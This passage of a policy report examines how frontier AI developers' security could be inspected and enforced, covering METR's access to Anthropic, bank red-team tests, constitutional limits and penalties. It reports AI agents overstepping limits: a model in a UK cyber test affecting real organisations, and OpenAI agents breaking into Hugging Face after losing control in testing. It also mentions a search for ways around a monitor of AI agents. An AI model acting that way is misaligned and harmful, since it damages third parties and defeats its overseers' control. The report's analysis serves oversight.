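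The access grew over the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. According to the review, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

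The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But the private version of the report contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than an auditor would have judged from the public version alone.

The same thing happened with the report's section on automated research. In public, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it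 plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A public claim about security could mislead in a similar way. The same company might truthfully say either "we have not yet fallen below SL3" or "we are right on the edge of SL3", and only someone who has seen the underlying figures can tell the public which description is fairer.

For its largest assessment, METR had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year, and reports that they held about fifteen interviews and had access to internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. An OC3 gang of ten people working for three months would spend about five times as much effort, so a security test on that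 scale would need a considerably bigger team.

METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

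The redactions may well have been justified, because estimates of algorithmic progress are closely related to the algorithmic insights that a security law should protect. But the public cannot check the conclusion, and a court probably could not use it against the company without seeing the evidence. An inspector checking compliance with a legal duty would also need to report to someone with the right to read everything, such as a regulator or a judge.

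### The terms of access and METR's independence

On 15 October Anthropic announced what it called employee-like access for METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic may not veto what they publish, and may require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic's power to redact looks narrower than it was for the November assessment, which mostly took place before the announcement and let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

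Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. METR has similar daily access but less authority. American law gives bank examiners the right to examine a bank's affairs and makes obstructing them a crime, so a bank cannot cancel part of an examination. METR has only an agreement, and midway through the autumn assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

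Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many personal ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. One member of the autumn team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

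METR can answer part of this. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of the models, and METR itself disclosed the job offer. Its findings were also unflattering. But METR says that its readiness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and a statutory inspector would not have that worry. According to its home page, METR also works with several of the leading developers, gives technical help to the EU AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute, so a regulator that wanted an entirely separate second opinion would have few organisations to ask.

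Access is of little use without a good test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control.

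Her objection applies much less to theft, because security testers have decades of practice and can see whether they reached the files. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, have already done related work. They spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for ways around the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

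### Simulated attacks on banks

Financial regulators routinely use this kind of testing. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. Specialists in threat intelligence study who would want to attack a particular bank and how those attackers have behaved elsewhere, then write attack scenarios. Accredited testers carry out the attacks on the bank's live systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its security staff respond as they would to a real intruder. Regulators follow the work from start to finish.

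The European Central Bank and national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Each country could decide whether to adopt it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for the financial institutions that supervisors select.

| | CBEST | TIBER-EU | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2014 | 2018 | January 2025 |
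| Legal force | Regulators ask major firms to take part | A common framework that countries could adopt | Binding on selected institutions |
| Frequency | Set by regulators | Set by national authorities | Normally at least every three years |
| Basis of the attack | Intelligence about the firm's likely attackers | The same | The same |

DORA's detailed rules require the attack phase to last at least twelve weeks and use several scenarios, and the authority's test managers supervise the test. An institution may use its own staff as testers under strict conditions, but must use outside testers for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only outside testers. In comparison, the American nuclear industry supplies its own mock attackers and will soon run all its exercises itself.

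The most useful idea for AI is the "leg-up", in which the few insiders who know about the test give testers who get stuck something a patient attacker would eventually have obtained, such as an employee's password. A small team cannot imitate a state service's years of preparation, but it can start with the access those years would have gained. An AI test could assume that an engineer has been bribed or a supplier compromised, and measure how close to the weights the testers could get. If the NSA chose the leg-ups, the testers would benefit from its knowledge without seeing the intelligence behind it.

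The Bank of England's summaries describe basic weaknesses that the tests keep finding, such as unpatched software, poor passwords, overly broad access rights and staff who fall for impostors. The tests find these weaknesses in large companies that regulators have supervised for decades and that already undergo ordinary audits. The summaries do not name the banks. Neither CBEST nor DORA has a pass mark, but a bank that does badly must agree on a plan to fix the weaknesses.

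This makes bank tests more useful for improving defences than for proving a violation. A bank has less reason to hide a weakness if finding it does not automatically lead to a fine. An attacker-class requirement would need some way to decide when a developer had failed, and the developer would argue over every leg-up given to the testers. The regulator could order repairs after a first defeat and penalise only a failure to make them, which is close to how the nuclear regulator has handled most lost exercises.

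A minimum DORA team also has only three testers, well below the ten professionals of OC3, let alone a state service, so an AI rule that copied the financial minimum would test against too weak an attacker. The testers would also have to spend more of their time on slow, quiet extraction and less on disruption, because a developer mainly needs to prevent the theft of its model weights, a very large file, whereas a bank needs to keep its services running.

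### Constitutional limits on entry in the United States

An American inspectorate would also have to respect the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get, because inspectors need no evidence of a violation if they chose the business under a neutral plan, such as one that covers every large developer once a year. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so an inspection can still be a surprise.

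The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said its cases had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels. Even for these industries, *New York v. Burger* (1987) requires a substantial government interest, a need for inspections without warrants, and a statute that limits the inspectors' discretion.

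Frontier AI would be a difficult fifth case. The government's interest in stopping a hostile state from stealing a dangerous model is at least as strong as its interest in regulating scrapyards. But AI developers have little history of regulation and need no licence, so a company could argue that it did not accept such inspections by entering the business. Legislators would be safer providing for warrants. Needing a warrant would rarely hinder inspectors except in an emergency, when courts already allow entry without one.

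Most of the difficulty is avoided if the company consents to inspection. A defence contractor agrees to reviews when it signs its contract, and a company that wants a facility clearance agrees to DCSA's visits. A reactor's owner accepts the nuclear regulator's inspectors as a condition of its licence.

It is less clear whether the Fourth Amendment covers compulsory private audits. It does not normally apply to searches by private parties, but in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) the Court applied it to railway companies that tested their workers under federal rules. A developer could argue that an auditor whom the FRONTIER Act forces it to admit is working for the government. The bill's enforcement process would help the government, because officials would have to go to court to collect a fine for refusing access. The hotel owners in *Patel* won partly because they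 could be arrested without first having a chance to object.

A warrant to inspect a data centre would not clearly permit a simulated attack. Testers spend months deceiving employees and breaking into live systems, which is a crime under American computer law without authorisation. A statute would have to require the company to arrange and authorise the test, as DORA does.

### Inspectors as a security risk

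Every inspector is another person who could leak information or be targeted by spies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit with public models. In May, somebody systematically probed its systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. It called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

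Even a good government tester can cause harm. In a cyber test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The incident exposed no weights, but a security test involving a capable model would need the same caution about internet access.

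The FRONTIER Act would make verification organisations' files a new target for spies. A verification organisation would have to keep each unredacted report and its supporting material for at least five years. With a report at least every six months, it would eventually hold ten or more for each client, all describing the client's weaknesses. Officials could also request the reports and supporting material. The bill requires rules for submitting and processing sensitive information securely, but it sets no security level for the verification organisation itself. A developer required to be at SL4 could therefore be assessed by an organisation at SL2, which a spy would target first.

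As in Illinois, the bill would let developers restrict how auditors read and copy documents, for reasons that include cybersecurity and national security. With verification organisations, developers could use only "narrowly tailored" protocols to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Weights and insights would normally qualify as trade secrets, but a developer might have trouble justifying a protocol meant only to prevent espionage. Any material limit on access would have to appear in the assessment report, which would discourage developers from using security as an excuse to limit access.

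Company laptops, like those Anthropic gave METR, keep files inside the developer's network and record what an assessor opens, but the assessor could still take what they remember to a rival developer. The FRONTIER Act sets no waiting period before an assessor may join a rival, and such moves are likely because there are few specialists. Congress could require a waiting period, along with the same vetting that the developer's own staff undergo.

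A security inspector can often do the job without seeing the most valuable secrets. An inspector can check who may open a file without reading it, and can judge a building's defences without knowing how the company trains its models. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention's "managed access" rules let the inspected party cover sensitive equipment while answering inspectors' questions. For a simulated theft, the developer can place a marked dummy file of the same size beside the real weights, so that testers can demonstrate a theft without copying the model.

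## What the sanctions amount to

Even a thorough inspection will not improve a developer's security if failing it costs less than building better defences. The table gives the largest penalty under each law or proposal, who can impose it and what they must prove. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

| Legal hook | Maximum penalty | Who imposes it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | A court, if the attorney general sues | The developer broke its own framework, failed to publish or report something, or made a false statement |
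| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same | Much the same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same | Much the same, or a missing audit |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order | A court, at the request of officials | The developer failed in a duty under the Act or disobeyed an order |
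| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice | An intentional or negligent breach, such as inadequate security or a refusal to hand over documents |
| Export controls | Civil: about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Criminal: $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison. Loss of export rights | The Commerce Department; a court in criminal cases | An export without a required licence; for a crime, that it was wilful |
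| Defence contracts | Loss of the contract (up to $200 million each in 2025); a ban on federal contracts, normally for up to three years | The contracting agency | A broken contract term; for a ban, serious misconduct or poor performance |
| False Claims Act | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim | A court, if the Justice Department or a whistleblower sues | The company knowingly made a false claim that mattered to the government's decision to pay |

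Only the AI Act directly fines a company for inadequate security. The state laws penalise a company for breaking its promises, export law for exporting without a licence, and the False Claims Act for lying to the government. A developer that promised little, exported nothing and sold nothing to the government could therefore have very weak defences without risking any American penalty now in force.

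An earlier New York bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, according to the industry association CCIA. The final maximum for repeat violations is $3 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that in Illinois, fines go to a state fund and private citizens cannot sue.

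The state maximums also depend on what counts as one violation. If a company leaves a copy of its weights on a poorly guarded server for a year, a court could count one violation in total, one per day, or one per broken promise in the framework. California's law doesn't specify which. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act counted each day separately, but the Future of Privacy Forum thought it might still be more lenient than the state laws, which do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day.

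### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and would save $1 billion a year by staying below the required security level. These figures are illustrative and do not describe a particular company. If the developer cares only about money, it will comply when

*p* × *F* ≥ *S*

where *p* is the probability that it has to pay the penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty and *S* is the saving. The economist Gary Becker made this reasoning standard in the study of law enforcement in 1968. With a probability of one half, the penalty must be at least $1 billion ÷ 0.5, or $2 billion.

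| Penalty | Maximum in the example | Expected cost at a probability of one half | What it would take to reach $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $500,000 | 2,000 violations |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, one repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | 668 violations, including the first |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | $182.5 million | Six such violations at once |
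| AI Act | $1.5 billion | $750 million | Revenue of about $67 billion |
| Loss of one defence contract | $200 million | $100 million | Ten such contracts |
| False Claims Act, if the whole contract counts as a loss | $600 million | $300 million | Contracts worth about $667 million |
| Export controls, civil fine | Twice the value of the exports | The value of the exports | $1 billion in unlicensed exports |

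The state fines are far too small to change this developer's decision. Even the larger fines in New York's earlier bill would have changed it only if the developer had committed 68 violations. The European fine comes closest and would be enough if the probability were two-thirds instead of one half. The export fine could be larger still, but it applies only if the developer needed a licence and exported without one.

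Halting sales would cost the company much more. It takes in about $137 million in revenue a day, so it would lose roughly $2 billion in 15 days. It would lose less profit than revenue, because it would save on the computing power it uses to serve customers. If it normally kept 40 cents of each dollar after such costs, sales would have to stop for about 37 days to reduce its profit by $2 billion. The June 2026 export order was shorter than that, though losses could continue after sales resumed because some customers might never come back.

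A one-half chance is probably generous. The regulator must discover the weakness and then prove it, and if each has a 70 per cent chance, the overall chance is only 49 per cent. Without an inspector, the chance of discovering a weakness that nobody has exploited could easily be below 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the penalty would have to be $10 billion, a fifth of the company's revenue. Legislators would find it easier to pay for inspections than to pass fines of that size.

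### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out some factors that make the developer more likely to comply. If its weights were stolen, the developer would lose its lead over whoever received them, so it would spend part of the $1 billion on security even without a law. But it has little reason to spend money preventing harm to other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack by a stolen model, so a legal duty is needed mainly for that spending.

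Damage to a developer's reputation could matter as much as the fine. If news that it had failed a security requirement cost it 1 per cent of its sales, or $500 million, the lost sales and the European fine would total $2 billion. Banks and governments might well move their business elsewhere, but if the leading developers are all about equally secure, customers would have nowhere safer to go.

Higher fines for later offences, as in New York and Illinois, give a company more reason to improve once a regulator has caught it. But a developer that avoided detection for three years would have saved $3 billion before paying any fine, and a fine based on a single year's turnover would not increase with the number of years.

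Victims could also sue the developer, but this threat is weak when the harm involves a stolen model. A victim would have to show that the attacker used a model stolen from the developer and that better security would have prevented the theft. The developer would argue that a foreign intelligence service caused the harm. If the victims won after a catastrophe, the damages could exceed the company's assets. Since the company couldn't pay more than it owned, the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than the size of the damages suggests.

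The formula also treats the company as one decision-maker, although the executives who choose to save money on security do not pay the company's fine. A personal penalty could influence them more than a much larger corporate one. The state fines fall on the developer, and export law and the FRONTIER Act allow prison only for wilful violations. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after hackers stole customer data. He received three years' probation for the cover-up, not for the weak security.

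Florida is testing a broader kind of personal responsibility. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the state's Attorney General asked the court to hold Altman "personally liable" for harm to Floridians. The state also wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case is about ChatGPT's effects on its users, but a ruling against Altman would make other executives more careful about what they approve.

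### California's suit against OpenAI

The most relevant enforcement case so far began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court.

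The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its first page two laws that are older than SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, a condition that harms or endangers the community. Bonta did not base the suit on SB 53. The state had said that the break-in did not meet that law's threshold for reporting (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 allows suits under the older laws because its duties apply in addition to those in other laws.

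The complaint argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

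Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. The company said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. In August it had also promised further controls on access to model weights, according to Lecher (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*.

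The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can count many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications about pelvic implants. At the full rate, OpenAI's penalties would reach $2 billion after 800,000 violations. Nuisance law has no fixed maximum, since the court orders whatever is needed to remove the danger. In 2019, three manufacturers agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint.

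The court order could matter more than the money, because a judge could require isolated test networks or outside monitoring and punish disobedience as contempt of court. But the judge would have no official security level to apply, and appeals could take years.

The same laws could apply to a company that protects its model weights poorly. If it described its defences as strong while its own reviewers warned that they were weak, the attorney general could call the description deceptive before any theft. A nuisance claim would be harder, because Hugging Face had already been attacked but the public would not yet have been. Bonta was also able to sue within four months because the victim noticed the break-in and the companies announced it, whereas a spy who copied weights would leave no such victim to report the theft.

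The suit also shows how hard it is to investigate a developer. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If an attorney general with subpoena powers struggles to get details of an incident the company has admitted, investigating a weakness the company denies would be harder still.

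SB 53 has had little visible effect so far. In September the Midas Project, an advocacy group, said OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing models without risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The attorney general does not appear to have sought a penalty under the Act since then.

### Settlements over contractors' false security claims

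The Justice Department has a longer record of penalising false claims about security. In 2021 it began using the False Claims Act, a law from the Civil War, against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. These are some of the resulting settlements:

| Contractor | Date | Amount | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with security rules in federal contracts |
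| Pennsylvania State University | October 2024 | $1.25 million | Failed to meet security requirements in 15 contracts |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Reported a security score far above its true one |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a system without required protections for work on 29 defence contracts |
| Illumina | July 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold agencies genetic sequencing systems with known security weaknesses |
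| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Lacked basic protections at a laboratory and reported a false score |

The MORSECORP case is the most useful for AI. The company reported a score of 104 to the defence department, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later found that the true score was −142, but the company took almost a year to correct the figure and had received a subpoena by then. The government did not have to show that anyone had broken in, and it could compare the score the company reported with the one the consultant found. If a developer told the department that it could withstand an OC3 attacker while an internal review placed it below SL3, prosecutors would have similar evidence.

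The amounts are small for a frontier developer. The largest is about 1 per cent of the $1 billion annual saving in the example. But they reflect the size of the contracts, and a false claim about a $200 million AI contract could cost far more. Prosecutors would have to show that the false claim mattered to the government's decision to pay. A developer could answer that the department knew about the developer's weak defences and kept buying, which would be a strong argument if officials had accepted poor security reports for years.

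The False Claims Act is better at uncovering violations than the AI laws because it pays whistleblowers, who can sue on the government's behalf and normally receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. A former Raytheon engineering director received about $1.5 million from the 2025 settlement. If a developer had to repay $600 million, the engineer who reported the violation could receive $90 million to $180 million. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation but offers them no reward. Adding one could make violations more likely to be detected, at little cost to the state.

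### Whether a government would stop a leading developer

Halting sales is the only sanction that would easily cost a developer more than it saves by not meeting the security requirements, but a government may be unwilling to use it. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces may depend on the developer's models, and a long halt could help foreign competitors. If the developer expects officials to back down, the threat of a halt will not change its behaviour, however much the halt would cost.

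The government's recent conduct supports this objection. The NSA reportedly kept using an Anthropic model during the defence department's dispute with the company, and the department suspended CMMC inspections to avoid losing suppliers. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its best models offline in June, but withdrew the order within three weeks. Officials are evidently willing to stop a leading developer briefly, but it is much less certain that they would do so for the year or more it might take to build SL4 defences.

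Partial restrictions are a more believable threat because they harm the public less. A regulator could let a company keep its existing customers but bar new ones, or let it sell its current models but not train a more capable one. In the example, a restriction that cut sales by 10 per cent would cost the developer $2 billion in about 146 days. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could restrict a model's use without stopping it entirely, and nuclear regulators can change a licence without revoking it.

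Bank regulators have used this approach on a company too important to close. In October 2024, TD Bank admitted failing to stop money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. A federal regulator also barred its two American retail banks from growing beyond $434 billion in assets, and could make them shrink by up to 7 per cent if they missed deadlines for improvement. Customers kept their accounts, and a similar limit on an AI developer's computing power would let its customers keep the models they already use.

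The choice of restriction also affects security. Halting sales leaves the weights on servers where a thief can still copy them, and deprives the company of money for better defences. Requiring the developer to delete spare copies, or to keep its newest model on an isolated network, reduces the risk immediately and slows the company enough to give it a reason to finish improving its defences.

Even partial restrictions are politically difficult to impose. Officials might hesitate to ban an American company from training its next model, because the ban could put it behind its foreign rivals. If every leading developer failed the same requirement, the government would also have to restrict all of them or explain why it had singled one out. Legislators could make the threat more credible by fixing the restrictions in advance and having them start automatically when a developer misses a deadline.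 Officials who wanted to spare the company would then have to grant a public exemption instead of doing nothing.
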